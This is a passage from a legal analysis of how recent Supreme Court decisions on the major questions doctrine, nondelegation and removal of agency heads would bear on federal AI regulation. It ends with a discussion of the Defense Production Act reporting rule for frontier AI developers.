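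Roberts replied that one limited decision by a specialized appeals court does not settle what a phrase means, and that tariffs differ in kind from the act's other powers because they take money from American importers. The Nixon episode is probably the government's best evidence, but it is weaker than it looks because Nixon originally relied on two other statutes, and his lawyers turned to IEEPA's predecessor only after someone sued. None of the eight presidents who had IEEPA available between 1977 and 2024 used it for tariffs.

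Trump has since reimposed some tariffs under other statutes, and challengers have sued over those too. Kavanaugh had predicted something like this, writing that the president had "checked the wrong statutory box." The other statutes require investigations or limit a tariff's rate or duration, so the ruling did constrain the president, though less than if the Court had held that Congress could not delegate the power at all.

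### How the votes divide

| Point | Justices who agreed |
|---|---|
| IEEPA does not authorize tariffs | Roberts, Gorsuch, Barrett, Kagan, Sotomayor, Jackson (6) |
| The major questions doctrine applies, and the tariffs fail it | Roberts, Gorsuch, Barrett (3) |
| Ordinary interpretation is enough to reject the tariffs | Kagan, Sotomayor, Jackson (3) |
| IEEPA authorizes tariffs clearly enough to satisfy the doctrine | Kavanaugh, Thomas, Alito (3) |
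| The doctrine does not apply to foreign-affairs statutes | Kavanaugh, Thomas, Alito (3) |

No statement about the major questions doctrine in the tariff decision had the support of five justices. But *West Virginia* and *Nebraska* were majority decisions, so lower courts must still apply their requirement of "clear congressional authorization."

Ronald Levin, a law professor writing in The Regulatory Review, thinks the major questions doctrine now looks more tenuous. He notes that nothing in Roberts's opinion suggests Roberts would have decided any point differently without it. In *Article I and the Major Questions Doctrine After Learning Resources*, Del Terzo (2026) considers the doctrine's future far from settled and expects the decision to matter well beyond trade.

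Levin is right that the doctrine had little effect on the outcome here, but that may be particular to tariffs. The doctrine only matters when an agency would otherwise win, and six justices thought the government lost on an ordinary reading of the statute. The three dissenters also accept some version of the doctrine. Kavanaugh described himself as a strong proponent of it but objected to using it in foreign affairs. Six of the nine justices could therefore apply the doctrine if a domestic AI rule came before the same Court.

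Gorsuch claimed that Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson had nearly accepted the major questions doctrine. He wrote that those of them on the Court in earlier cases had read broad statutes to their full extent, but that the three were now reading one narrowly for reasons that resembled the doctrine. Kagan denied that she had converted. She said she had used the same method each time, and that it would sometimes favor the executive and sometimes not, because Congress writes different kinds of delegation.

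### What makes a question major

In the part of the opinion with three votes, Roberts gave several reasons for treating the tariffs as extraordinary. No president had used IEEPA to impose tariffs in the law's half century. The claimed power would have transformed the president's role, because Congress had always limited tariff powers and this one had no limit on amount, duration or scope. The stakes were also very large, since the government itself cited projections that the tariffs would cut the deficit by $4 trillion.

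Max Sarinsky, the legal director of an institute that had filed a brief asking the Court for more clarity, turns these reasons into a test in Notice & Comment's *Tallying the Votes from Learning Resources*. On his account, the doctrine applies only if the claimed power meets all three conditions:

- It is unheralded, meaning that the executive has not claimed it under the statute before.
- It would transform the role that Congress gave the agency or president.
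- It has vast economic and political significance.

He counts at least five votes for this, and probably six. The count is shaky because Roberts never wrote that all three conditions are necessary, and three of the six votes come from justices who reject the doctrine altogether. Those three would presumably not apply it even to a power that met all three conditions.

The dissenters divided the test differently. Kavanaugh treated economic and political significance as the usual trigger, and considered novelty only when asking whether Congress had clearly authorized the power. Gorsuch had gone further in *West Virginia*, where he suggested that political significance alone, or billions of dollars in private costs, could be enough to trigger the doctrine. Some lower courts have followed him, according to Sarinsky.

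The vote count supports a more modest version of Sarinsky's conclusion. If a rule were expensive and controversial but neither new nor transformative, a challenger invoking the doctrine might win the votes of Gorsuch and the three dissenters. The fifth vote would have to come from Roberts or Barrett, and neither wrote anything in the tariff case that treats cost and controversy as enough to trigger the doctrine.

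### Gorsuch's clear statement and Barrett's context

When the doctrine applies, judges must decide how clear a statute has to be. Justices Gorsuch and Barrett both voted against the tariffs under the doctrine, but they spent much of their separate opinions arguing about this question.

Gorsuch treats the doctrine as a clear-statement rule. A judge must reject a claim of extraordinary power unless Congress clearly granted it, even if the executive's reading of the statute is the more natural one. He bases the rule on Article I, which gives legislative power to Congress, and argues that the rule is much older than its name. One of his examples is a 1786 English case about the Company of Cutlers, a body of knife makers that Parliament had given broad power over its members. The court held that the company had unlawfully seized some badly made forks, because forfeiture was an extraordinary power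 that Parliament had not expressly granted.

Barrett thinks the doctrine helps a judge find the most natural reading and should never displace it. She illustrated this in *Nebraska* with a parent who hands a babysitter a credit card and says to make sure the kids have fun. The babysitter takes them to an amusement park for two days, with a night in a hotel. The trip is fun, so the literal words cover it, but most people would say the parent had not approved it. A reasonable reader of a statute likewise expects Congress to make the biggest policy choices itself and to give some sign when it has delegated one.

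Gorsuch answered that the example supports his side. He said the same trip might be fine if one parent had left the children with the other, so the intuition comes from a background rule about what agents may do. He also argued that common sense cannot explain *Brown & Williamson*, because nicotine plainly met the definition of a drug. Barrett replied that she had never relied on common sense alone, since context also includes the Constitution and legal conventions. She mainly objected that a stronger rule would have judges override valid laws, and asked "who are we to get in the way" if Congress may constitutionally give the executive a power.

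Barrett and Gorsuch might still agree in most cases. Barrett wrote that their only disagreement may be over how clear Congress must be. As she understands Gorsuch, Congress must always speak precisely when it delegates a major power, whereas she would accept less obvious clues. Gorsuch denied that he was requiring specific words, and said that "tax on imported goods" would have served as well as "tariff."

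Sarinsky counts at least five justices, and plausibly eight, as sharing Barrett's view. Five is defensible because Roberts quoted her *Nebraska* opinion several times, though that count again includes three justices who do not apply the doctrine. Eight seems too many because Kavanaugh wrote that the doctrine is distinct from routine interpretation and makes a difference only where the executive would otherwise win, which seems closer to Gorsuch's view.

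Lower courts have not settled on one version of the major questions doctrine. Troutner (2026), in *Meltdown in the Major Questions Doctrine*, finds a different account of it in each of the seven opinions in the tariff case. He also reports that a Ninth Circuit judge seemed to read the case as requiring a clear statement. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The Roberts Court Rejects Trump's Tariffs* (2026) counts four opinions that embrace the doctrine, each differently.

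### One AI license under four approaches

Congress could create an AI agency and tell it to issue "safety requirements" for frontier models. The agency might require tests and incident reports for four years, then start requiring a license to train any model above a compute threshold. A developer could sue, arguing that the licensing requirement is a major question.

Gorsuch would look for statutory language that clearly covers requiring permission to train. Either "license" or "approval before training begins" would be enough, but "safety requirements" probably would not, because he distrusts broad words as a basis for extraordinary powers, even when they naturally cover the case.

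Under Barrett's approach, the agency could use the rest of the act to support its case. Provisions on how to apply for permission or appeal a refusal would help. Troutner notes that the clues Barrett discussed in *Nebraska* include a history of similar actions and an unusually large budget. If the act funded only a few dozen testers and included no procedure for applications, that would suggest Congress never had licensing in mind.

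Kavanaugh applied four factors to the tariffs, and the agency would do fairly well on most of them. The statute is recent and focused on AI, licensing frontier models is within the agency's expertise, and the agency is relying on a central provision. Its record is weaker because it did not claim the power for four years.

Kagan would not apply the major questions doctrine, but the agency could still lose. She reads a delegation in light of how Congress normally grants that kind of power, and in the tariff case that practice counted heavily against the president. If Congress usually specifies who needs a license and on what terms, a statute that doesn't would weaken the agency's case. The developer would only need to show that the agency's reading of the statute was not the best one.

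An express power to require a license before training an AI model would probably satisfy all four. A challenger could still claim that the agency had used the power unreasonably, or that Congress had given it too little guidance.

### Emergencies and foreign affairs

The government argued that the doctrine should not apply to emergency statutes, because Congress writes them broadly on purpose. Roberts rejected this, noting that dozens of IEEPA emergencies remain in force, including one that began with the Iranian hostage crisis more than four decades ago. He also refused to make an exception for foreign affairs, and concluded that "there is no major questions exception to the major questions doctrine."

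Only Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett joined the part of the U.S. Supreme Court opinion that contains that sentence, so the Court has not adopted it. The rejection of an emergency exception has firmer support, because the majority in *Nebraska* had already rejected a nearly identical argument. The passage on foreign affairs has no such backing, and Roberts kept it narrow. He reasoned that the Constitution gives the peacetime tariff power to Congress alone, and he left open the question of other powers that affect foreign relations.

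Kavanaugh would exempt all of foreign affairs from the major questions doctrine. He argued that Congress has given presidents broad discretion in that field since the founding, so courts misread its intent when they presume against broad delegations. He cited the 2001 law that authorized "necessary and appropriate force" after the September 11 attacks. Under the Court's principal opinion in a 2004 case, that law permitted the detention of enemy fighters, although its text did not mention detention.

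Gorsuch would relax the doctrine only where the president also has constitutional power. The 2001 law meets that test because the president commands the armed forces, but a law on peacetime tariffs does not. He worried that an exception based on a statute's foreign-policy purpose would have no clear limit, and asked whether *West Virginia* would count as a foreign-affairs case because climate change is a global problem. AI regulation raises the same difficulty, because the government's lawyers could describe a license for domestic developers as either a safety rule or a tool of competition with China.

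Six justices would read the statute by ordinary methods if a measure plainly concerned foreign relations, as export controls on AI models do. The three dissenters would not apply the major questions doctrine to such a measure, and Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson never apply it. The government would have a better chance than with a domestic rule, but it would still have to win on the text, which it failed to do in February.

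### Is every AI rule major?

Whether a federal AI rule is a major question depends on how much power the agency claims, not on how important AI is. The U.S. Supreme Court reserved the doctrine for "extraordinary cases" and looked at what EPA was trying to do, since climate change had been just as important when EPA was telling individual plants to run more cleanly. Companies that oppose AI regulation could still argue that any federal AI rule is a major question because the industry is huge and the subject politically charged. They would have some support in Gorsuch's earlier opinion and in the lower-court decisions that treat significance as enough.

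The most useful counterexample is *Biden v. Missouri* (2022), in which the Court upheld a Biden administration rule requiring vaccines for millions of health-care workers. The statute gave the government a general power to set safety requirements for health-care facilities but did not mention vaccines. Kavanaugh relied on the case in his tariff dissent and called the requirement undoubtedly major. The Court emphasized that the government regularly required such workers to take safety precautions and that state vaccination rules for them were common. By contrast, it blocked the vaccine-or-test rule for 84 million people partly because the workplace safety agency had never issued a broad public health regulation of that kind.

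AI rules would fall at different points along this range. If Congress directed an agency in a new AI act to collect reports of serious incidents, a rule on what to report would be neither unheralded nor transformative. The same goes for raising a compute threshold that Congress told the agency to revise. A general ban on training larger models, under an act that covered only testing, would look much more like the Clean Power Plan.

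Agencies that rely on older statutes face greater legal risk. An agency's first use of an old law to regulate AI is necessarily new, and challengers could also point to Congress's failure to pass AI bills. Roberts counted it against the EPA that Congress had repeatedly declined to enact a similar program. If the bills now before Congress fail and the Commerce Department then builds much the same system under an older law, a court could count that failure against the department. It is debatable whether a bill's failure shows that the agency lacks the power, though, because bills fail for many reasons, including a belief in Congress that the agency already has it.

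Roberts gave weight to the fact that no president had used IEEPA to impose tariffs in the statute's first half century. A new AI statute could face the same objection as it ages. If an agency waits for the technology to mature before using its strongest powers, a court may count the delay against it. The agency could reduce that risk by stating early how it interprets those powers, even if it doesn't yet need them.

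### Who should make the large choices

Kagan's dissent in *West Virginia*, which Gorsuch quotes at length, contains the best-known argument against the doctrine. She wrote that members of Congress often lack the knowledge to regulate a subject well, and "know they don't know enough." They also can't see far ahead, as she later said of AI at the *Loper Bright* oral argument, so they write broad grants of authority and let agencies deal with new problems. On this view, Congress may have wanted agencies to put a broad statute to new and important uses, and a judge who requires the statute to mention each one specifically defeats its purpose.

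The majority in *West Virginia* started from the opposite presumption, that Congress means to make major policy decisions itself. In the tariff case, Gorsuch defended that presumption mostly by comparing the consequences of the two mistakes a court can make. Congress can pass a law granting a power that judges wrongly denied, but it can take back a power they wrongly found only with the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers, and few presidents give up power willingly. A later president with quite different aims can also use loose language in a statute. The government admitted at argument that its reading would let a future president put tariffs on gasoline-powered cars to fight climate change.

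This asymmetry is real, but Gorsuch probably overstates it. Kavanaugh pointed out that either chamber can refuse to fund a program, so Congress can resist without a two-thirds vote. Congress can also be slow to grant a power that a court has denied, which matters more for AI than for tobacco. During a delay of several years, developers could release several generations of models that the agency had no authority to control.

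Congress can narrow the disagreement by naming the largest powers it is willing to grant, such as licensing a model or halting its training, but it can't name a measure that nobody has thought of when the law passes. Kagan would let the agency take such a measure if the law's broad words, read in context, cover it. Gorsuch would require the agency to get new authority from Congress first, and he considers the delay part of the constitutional design.

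## FCC v. Consumers' Research and the limits on what Congress may delegate

Clear statutory language can protect an agency under Loper Bright and the major questions doctrine, but not under the nondelegation doctrine. A statute that plainly gave an agency unlimited power over AI would still violate that doctrine. The Supreme Court has struck down only two statutes on this ground, both in 1935, and it declined to make the test stricter in FCC v. Consumers' Research in June 2025.

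### The test and the two statutes that failed it

Under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress may not give away its legislative power, but it may give officials discretion in carrying out a law. Courts usually distinguish the two with a test from a 1928 tariff case, *J. W. Hampton, Jr., & Co. v. United States*. Congress had set a duty of four cents a pound on barium dioxide and let the president adjust it by up to 50 percent to offset differences between US and foreign production costs. Chief Justice William Howard Taft wrote that such a law is valid if it contains an "intelligible principle" that the official must follow.

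Justice Kagan restated the test in the Supreme Court's *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025). A judge asks whether Congress made clear the general policy the agency must pursue and the limits of its authority. Congress's standards should also let courts and the public check whether the agency has followed the law. Congress must give more guidance when it grants more power.

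Both 1935 cases involved powers Congress gave the president. In *Panama Refining Co. v. Ryan*, Congress let him bar the transport of certain petroleum products but did not say when or why he should. In *A. L. A. Schechter Poultry Corp. v. United States*, it let him approve "codes of fair competition" for trades and industries across the country, guided only by a statement of general aims, such as rehabilitating and expanding the economy.

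Since then the Court has upheld some very loosely worded delegations. They let agencies regulate broadcasting in the "public interest," set "just and reasonable" rates, and stop companies from distributing voting power "unfairly or inequitably" among their shareholders. In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), the statute required EPA to set air-quality standards at levels "requisite to protect the public health." The Court upheld it in an opinion by Justice Antonin Scalia, which read "requisite" to mean neither lower nor higher than necessary.

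The rule that broader power needs more guidance also comes from *Whitman*. The opinion contrasted a narrow technical task, defining which grain elevators count as "country elevators," with setting rules that affect the entire national economy. A statute covering all uses of AI would be close to the second kind. A statute covering only a few developers of frontier models would be narrower, though their products could still affect much of the economy.

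### A charge on phone bills

The 2025 case concerned a charge that appears on most American phone bills. Since 1934 federal law has aimed to make phone service available to everyone at reasonable prices, a goal later called universal service. Regulators first pursued it by letting carriers charge some customers more so that others could pay less. In 1996 Congress replaced most of this with an explicit fund. Every carrier providing interstate service must contribute, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) spends the money on subsidies for rural areas, poor households, schools, libraries and rural hospitals.

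Each quarter the FCC divides the fund's projected costs by the carriers' projected revenue. For the first quarter of 2022 the result was 25.2 percent, so a carrier expecting $100 million in covered revenue owed $25.2 million, which it could pass on to its customers. Consumers' Research, a nonprofit, joined a carrier and several consumers in asking the FCC to set the rate at zero, arguing that the scheme was unconstitutional. The FCC did not respond, and the challengers sued.

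The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for them on an unusual theory. It doubted that Congress had given the FCC enough guidance and that the FCC could rely on a private company to estimate the fund's costs. It declined to decide either point but held that the combination was unconstitutional. The Supreme Court reversed 6–3 in an opinion by Kagan. She wrote that the two objections concern different problems, an agency legislating and a private body governing, so combining them does not make the challenge stronger.

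The private company's role was constitutional because the FCC had the final say. The company recommended projections, which the FCC could revise before setting the rate. Kagan contrasted this with a 1936 case about a law that let some coal producers set wages and hours for the rest of their industry. Under the same rule, an AI law could let private auditors or an industry standards body propose safety tests, but an agency would have to decide whether to adopt them.

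### Why Congress did not need to name a number

The challengers mainly argued that the contributions were taxes, and that Congress must set a definite limit, such as a rate or a dollar cap, on any tax it lets an agency collect. The 1996 law doesn't set a rate or a dollar cap.

Kagan replied that the Court had twice refused to create a special rule for taxes, first in *Hampton* and again in 1989. Such a rule would also endanger many other laws. The Federal Reserve Board, for instance, charges the regional reserve banks whatever is "sufficient" to cover its expenses.

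She also thought a number would be a poor test of whether Congress had kept control. Under the challengers' rule, a law letting the FCC collect any amount up to $5 trillion would be valid because Congress had picked the figure, even though the agency would be free to do almost anything. A law with strict conditions but no figure would be invalid, even if those conditions left the agency little choice.

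The 1996 law tells the FCC to collect an amount "sufficient" to support universal service. The challengers read this as a minimum that left the FCC free to collect more. Kagan read it as both a minimum and a maximum. She used an example from oral argument: if you asked a friend to order sufficient food for five people and 500 boxes of pizza arrived, you would not think the friend had followed your instructions.

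Limiting the FCC to the money sufficient for universal service would have no effect if the agency could define universal service however it liked. Kagan found that the rest of the statute restricts the definition by naming the groups that should benefit and describing the services they should get. A service must be essential to education, public health or public safety, a substantial majority of residential customers must already subscribe to it, and it must be affordable.

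The challengers also objected that the law defines universal service as an "evolving level" of service, which the FCC updates as technology advances. Kagan considered this a direction from Congress, and a nearly inevitable one, because a program that promised a landline in every home would be obsolete by now. The FCC could pay for different services over time, but it had to apply the same criteria to each. This is probably the most useful part of the opinion for AI regulation, since it supports a law that fixes the criteria for covering a model and lets the list of covered models change.

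### How the statute survived

Kagan's argument depends on reading the criteria as requirements, which is debatable because under the statute the FCC "shall consider the extent to which" a service meets them. Since 1997, the FCC had said that it must consider every criterion but that a service need not satisfy them all. Kagan relied on the government's contrary statement at oral argument and on the Court's duty, under Loper Bright, to interpret the law independently.

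Justice Gorsuch called this rewriting the statute. He pointed to a 2017 program that might now be illegal. It subsidized some high-speed internet services that most households had not yet bought. Kagan also declined to rule on two provisions that let the FCC fund "advanced" and "additional" services, because the challengers had made no specific argument against them. Gorsuch took her decision not to rule as a sign that the majority could not defend the provisions.

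His criticism of the reading is fairly strong, because a duty to consider something does not normally mean a duty to achieve it. It also shows that an agency can win a nondelegation case and still end up with less power than it thought it had, because the Court may uphold the statute by narrowing it. An analysis in the Harvard Law Review, *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), identified narrow reading as Kagan's preferred method. It suggested that challengers to the president's tariffs might find five votes more easily by arguing about the statute than about the Constitution, and three months later the Court did decide the tariff case on the statute.

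### Kavanaugh's reasons for keeping a loose test

Justice Kavanaugh joined Kagan's opinion and wrote separately that officials who use discretion to carry out a law are exercising the executive power that Article II of the Constitution gives the president. Congress has granted such discretion since 1789, when it told the president to write the regulations for paying wounded veterans' pensions. Judges who limit these grants too strictly would interfere with the president's job as well as with Congress's.

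Justice Kavanaugh thought that Congress can't hand over an entire subject without guidance, but that the limit is a matter of degree. He thought the existing test had lasted partly because nobody could agree on a workable replacement. He also argued that the major questions doctrine and the end of Chevron deference had eased the problem. The Harvard analysis calls this a retreat, because he had seemed open to a stricter doctrine in 2019.

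As with the major questions doctrine, Kavanaugh would be more lenient about delegations involving national security and foreign policy, and Gorsuch agrees that delegations in foreign affairs raise fewer problems. A law on exporting AI models would therefore be safer from a nondelegation challenge than one on selling them in the United States.

Independent agencies worried him more. Their leaders were not elected, and the president could not freely fire them, so voters had nobody to hold responsible for a bad rule. He suggested that the Court could either let presidents fire these officials at will or apply a stricter nondelegation test to independent agencies, perhaps by requiring Congress to approve their rules.

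### Gorsuch's dissent

Gorsuch, joined by Justices Thomas and Alito, would prefer to replace the modern test, but the challengers had not asked for that. He argued that the phone charge failed even that lenient test.

Gorsuch started from the rule, which the majority also accepted, that Congress must give an agency more guidance when it grants the agency more power. He said Congress might give an agency wide leeway to design a tax stamp, but must give "far more detailed instructions" for regulating an entire industry. He counted taxation among the government's greatest powers. As far as he could tell, the Court had never let an agency impose a domestic tax unless Congress had set the rate, apart from some old property taxes where Congress capped the total. He said the laws that Kagan cited involved fees, which are naturally limited because they can only cover the cost of a service or of a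 burden that the payer creates.

Gorsuch also argued that the FCC's record showed how little the statute constrained it. In 1996 the FCC was debating whether to subsidize touch-tone phones, and by 2023 it was paying for Wi-Fi on school buses. The fund paid out about $2.29 billion in 1998 and $8.59 billion in 2024, nearly double after adjusting for inflation. Kagan answered that some programs were only starting in 1998. Measured from 1999, the inflation-adjusted charge to carriers rose from $7.4 billion to $8.4 billion. Her baseline seems fairer for judging how the FCC used its discretion once the programs were running, but steady spending doesn't prove that the law required the FCC to keep it steady.

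Gorsuch wrote that phrases the Court has accepted in one field may mean almost nothing in another. The Court has accepted "public interest" in broadcast licensing, where the government must divide a limited supply of publicly owned airwaves. It has accepted "just and reasonable" in setting prices for monopolies, where the words have a long history in the common law. Gorsuch also doubted that long lists of goals help, because an agency that may balance several unrelated goals can justify nearly any result.

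Gorsuch thought even an absurdly high cap would be worth having. He argued that members of Congress would never vote for a $5 trillion phone tax, because they would have to explain it to their constituents. Kagan asked whether a limit restrains the agency, whereas Gorsuch also cared whether voters can tell who made the decision.

### Three grants of power over AI

Neither opinion discusses AI, but both give enough reasoning to predict how three possible grants would fare. Suppose Congress tells an agency to make binding rules for one of these purposes:

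| What Congress tells the agency to do | Majority's test | Dissent's approach |
|---|---|---|
| "Regulate AI in the public interest" | Probably fails, if nothing else in the act narrows it | Fails |
| "Prevent unreasonable risk to public safety from frontier models" | Probably stands | Probably fails |
| The same, with listed factors and limits | Stands | May stand, depending on the limits |

The phrase "public interest" would not by itself make the first grant unconstitutional. Kagan wrote that the phrase takes its meaning from the purposes of the statute around it, and the broadcasting law had plenty of surrounding text. A bare sentence about AI, with no such text, would cover hospitals, banks, schools and video games without specifying whether safety, jobs, competition or privacy matters most. A grant that broad is uncomfortably close to the codes of fair competition in *Schechter*. Still,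 the grant would only probably fail, because the Court has not struck down a statute this way in 90 years and prefers to read statutes as constitutional. If the act opened with findings about a particular danger, judges could use them to narrow the grant.

The second grant has a policy, public safety, and some boundaries. The agency may act only on frontier models and only against unreasonable risks. By Kagan's reasoning about "sufficient," the word "unreasonable" would prevent the agency both from ignoring a grave danger and from imposing heavy burdens to remove a trivial one. The phrase is about as specific as "requisite to protect the public health." The grant's main weakness is that it leaves open what the agency can do about a risk, from requiring a report to banning a model. The majority would probably treat much of that choice as policy judgment that Congress may leave to an agency.

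Gorsuch would see an agency regulating an industry on the basis of one phrase, "unreasonable risk." The government's best reply would be that the phrase is an old idea from negligence law, which gives it the kind of history he looks for. But judges in negligence cases can usually compare a defendant's conduct with what careful people in the same position do. Practice is much less settled on how much risk from a frontier model is reasonable, so he would probably say that the agency was itself making the law.

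For the third grant, suppose the act lists four factors: the severity of a harm, its likelihood, the cost of precautions and the model's benefits. The act also confines the agency to models above a compute threshold, lets it require only testing, incident reports and security measures, and forbids it to halt a model unless it finds that the model could help cause mass deaths. This grant comfortably passes the majority's test because the policy is clear and the agency's powers have definite limits.

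The factors would do little to persuade Gorsuch, because the agency would still weigh safety against cost and benefit however it saw fit. The limits would help more. He accepts that Congress may set a policy and let officials fill in the details, and that it may make a law's effect depend on facts that officials find. A rule requiring developers to take a specified step if the agency finds that their model has a specified ability fits that description much better than a general duty to balance risks.

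If the act also charged developers to fund the regulator, the majority would accept an amount "sufficient" to cover the regulator's expenses. Gorsuch might too, as long as the charge only covered the cost of supervising the companies that paid it. He would object if it funded something else, such as retraining workers who lost their jobs.

### The refrigerant petition

Opponents of broad delegation soon brought the Court another case, this one about the federal phase-down of hydrofluorocarbons, refrigerants that trap heat. EPA decides how much of these chemicals each company may produce and consume. In 2025 the D.C. Circuit upheld EPA's method of allocating those amounts. The New Civil Liberties Alliance, representing a company in the refrigerant aftermarket, asked the Supreme Court to overturn the ruling on nondelegation grounds.

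*Supreme Court rebuffs bid to curb EPA climate authority* (Clark, 2026) reports that on June 22, 2026, the justices refused to hear the case without giving a reason. The alliance's president, Mark Chenoweth, called the current doctrine "broken, possibly beyond repair." Such a refusal sets no precedent and does not mean that the justices agreed with the lower court, but it does suggest limited interest in taking up the subject. Four justices must vote to hear a case, so the three who dissented in 2025 would have needed another vote.

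### Trump v. Slaughter

A week later, in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court changed who controls many of the powers that Congress has delegated. President Trump had fired Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), in March 2025. The law let a president remove commissioners only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office," and Trump had alleged none of these. The Court held 6–3 that this protection was unconstitutional and overruled what remained of *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had upheld it.

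Chief Justice Roberts wrote that officials who exercise executive power must answer to the president, who must be able to fire them at will. He said the decision did not settle whether this applies to the Federal Reserve or to bodies such as the Tax Court. But the reasoning covers most agencies that make and enforce rules, so Congress probably can no longer create an AI commission whose members the president can fire only for cause.

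Gorsuch agreed with the result and wrote alone about what should come next. The commissioners lost their protection, but the FTC kept its power to write rules against "unfair or deceptive" practices. Other formerly independent agencies keep their powers over broadcasting, energy and financial markets. Congress may have granted those powers only because it thought no president would control them. A president who controls all these powers could combine them, so a company that survived an investigation by one agency might face a new rule from a second and a prosecution from a third.

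As in the tariff case, he doubted that Congress could override a veto to take the powers back. He wanted the courts to limit delegation through the nondelegation doctrine, the major questions doctrine and other tools. Jacob Sullum made much the same case in the libertarian magazine Reason the next day. In *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional*, the law firm Gibson Dunn expects these doctrines to be a basis for continued litigation.

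The main reply, in Roberts's majority opinion, is that when one elected person is responsible for an agency, voters know whom to blame for its mistakes and can vote that person out. Roberts also rejected the idea that an agency legislates when it gives content to a vague statute. He called the FTC's mandate on unfair practices "startlingly abstract," but wrote that fleshing out such laws is "executive through and through." Kavanaugh's opinion from the year before also supports this reply, because he proposed a stricter test for independent agencies as an alternative to letting presidents fire their leaders, and presidents can now fire them.

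The reply is convincing about who is responsible but barely addresses how much power that person should have. Presidential elections are a weak check on any particular rule because they happen once every four years and cover every issue at once. Gorsuch's argument about what Congress intended also has a gap, as he partly admitted. Congress has given sweeping powers to departments that presidents always controlled, too, so it may not have cared much about independence.

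Justice Sotomayor's dissent, joined by Kagan and Jackson, supports Gorsuch's history more than his remedy. She wrote that independence was centrally important to Congress when it created these agencies, and she warned that Congress now has little hope of reining in the executive branch. But she would have kept the removal protections and did not call for a stricter nondelegation doctrine, and all three justices had voted to uphold the phone charge. Gorsuch's position still has about three votes, unless some of them or some of Roberts's majority change their minds.

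The argument about mistaken assumptions would not apply to a new AI law. Congress would know that the president controlled the regulator, and all three serious bills pending in December 2026 would put it in the Commerce Department, whose secretary the president can already fire. The concern about concentrated power would remain, because a president could use an AI license to reward or punish a developer for unrelated reasons. Congress could reduce the veto problem by making the agency's strongest powers expire after a few years, since a president cannot veto the expiry of a law. But if Congress could not agree to renew them, the regulator would lose those powers whether or not the models had become safer.

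## Older statutes stretched to AI: developer reporting and federal override of state laws

Because there is no general AI statute, both recent administrations have looked for power in laws that Congress wrote for other purposes. President Biden's officials used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make AI developers report their largest training runs. President Trump's officials have looked to communications and consumer-protection law for ways to displace state AI rules. The same legal test applies whether an agency is tightening regulation, as under Biden, or trying to loosen it, as under Trump. A statute must give the agency the power it claims, and since Loper Bright judges decide independently whether it does. The reporting duty had much firmer support in the statutory text than either of the claims against state laws.

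### Who had to report, and what

Biden's order of October 30, 2023 directed the secretary of commerce to require information from companies developing "dual-use foundation models." These are large, general-purpose models that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons. In practice, the reporting duty covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a threshold Commerce could revise as the technology changed.

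Commerce began with a mandatory survey in January 2024. In September it proposed a permanent rule, published in the Federal Register (2024). Each quarter, a company would have had to notify Commerce if it planned within six months to train a model using more than 10^26 operations. The same went for acquiring a computing cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations a second, which at full theoretical speed could complete a training run of that size in about 12 days. Commerce would then have sent questions, with 30 days to answer, on these subjects:

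- the company's training activities and how it protected them from attack
- who owned and held the model's weights, the numerical parameters that training produces, and how the company secured them
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for flaws and dangerous abilities
- anything else about the model's safety and reliability, or about risks to national security

Commerce estimated that at most 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and that reporting would take them a total of 5,000 hours a year. It noted that almost every model then in use fell below the threshold for models. Companies that failed to report would have risked civil and criminal penalties, according to Hinckley Allen's *Executive Branch Continues to Take Steps to Regulate AI*.

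### The case for and against the Defense Production Act

The act lets the president prepare American industry to supply the national defense. One section lets him "require such reports" from any person "as may be necessary or appropriate, in his discretion," to enforce or administer the act. That explicitly includes collecting information for studies of whether American industry can support the national defense. Presidents had delegated this power to the Commerce Department, which regularly used it to survey important industries about matters such as supply chains and research.

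Commerce tied each of its questions to defense. Makers of military equipment, surveillance devices and cybersecurity software already used AI, so the government needed to know which companies were building the most capable models, and whether those models were reliable enough for military use and secure against tampering. It also had to prepare the defense industry for enemies who might use such models to develop weapons.

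The text strongly supports this reading. In Loper Bright, Chief Justice Roberts listed "appropriate" among the words that signal Congress has granted discretion, and "in his discretion" is even plainer. A judge would still decide what counts as administering the act, but within that limit, choosing 10^26 over some other number would be a policy decision. Days after Loper Bright, Dean Ball wrote in Hyperdimensional's *What Overruling Chevron Means for AI* that the act "unambiguously allows" the reporting duty in Biden's order.

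A developer's best counterargument would have been that the rule went beyond the act's purpose. The act defines "national defense" as programs including military production, homeland security and space, plus "any directly related activity." Protecting the public from a dangerous chatbot is not obviously on that list. Biden's order concerned safe and trustworthy AI in general, and some of Commerce's questions, such as its request for test results on whether a model could copy itself, fit that aim better than they fit industrial planning. The developer could also have argued that a study of an industry covers a single point in time, whereas this rule would have required reports every quarter until a developer had nothing to report for seven quarters in a row.

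The second argument is fairly weak, because the act lists industry studies as only one part of the power. The first might have succeeded against particular questions, but the core of the rule would probably have survived. A judge could easily see why the Pentagon's suppliers need to know whether a model is secure, but might have objected to the open-ended demand for other safety information.

### Why a report is easier to defend than a license

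If Commerce had used the same section to require approval before any training run above 10^26 operations, it would have had to argue that a power to obtain information about an activity includes a power to stop it. The section mentions reports, records, inspections and sworn testimony, which are all ways to obtain information, but it doesn't mention permission. Commerce's argument would have resembled the government's failed argument that a power to regulate imports includes a power to tax them.

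A licensing requirement would also burden companies more than a reporting duty. A company that files a report can keep training, and if a court later strikes down the duty, the company has lost some staff time and disclosed some secrets. A company waiting for a license could fall months behind its competitors. A licensing requirement is therefore much more likely to trigger the major questions doctrine, especially since Commerce had a long record of industry surveys but no similar record of licensing under this section.

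Ball supported basic reporting but worried that it could turn into something closer to licensing. Companies would be exchanging emails with Commerce officials, who might say they disliked a safety practice or wanted a release delayed until after an election. Only the company would have standing to sue, and Ball was unsure what legal grounds it would have. A company that depends on the government's goodwill might just comply. So a reporting duty is easier to defend partly because an agency could apply the most intrusive pressure informally, without a rule that a court can review.

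### The end of the reporting rule

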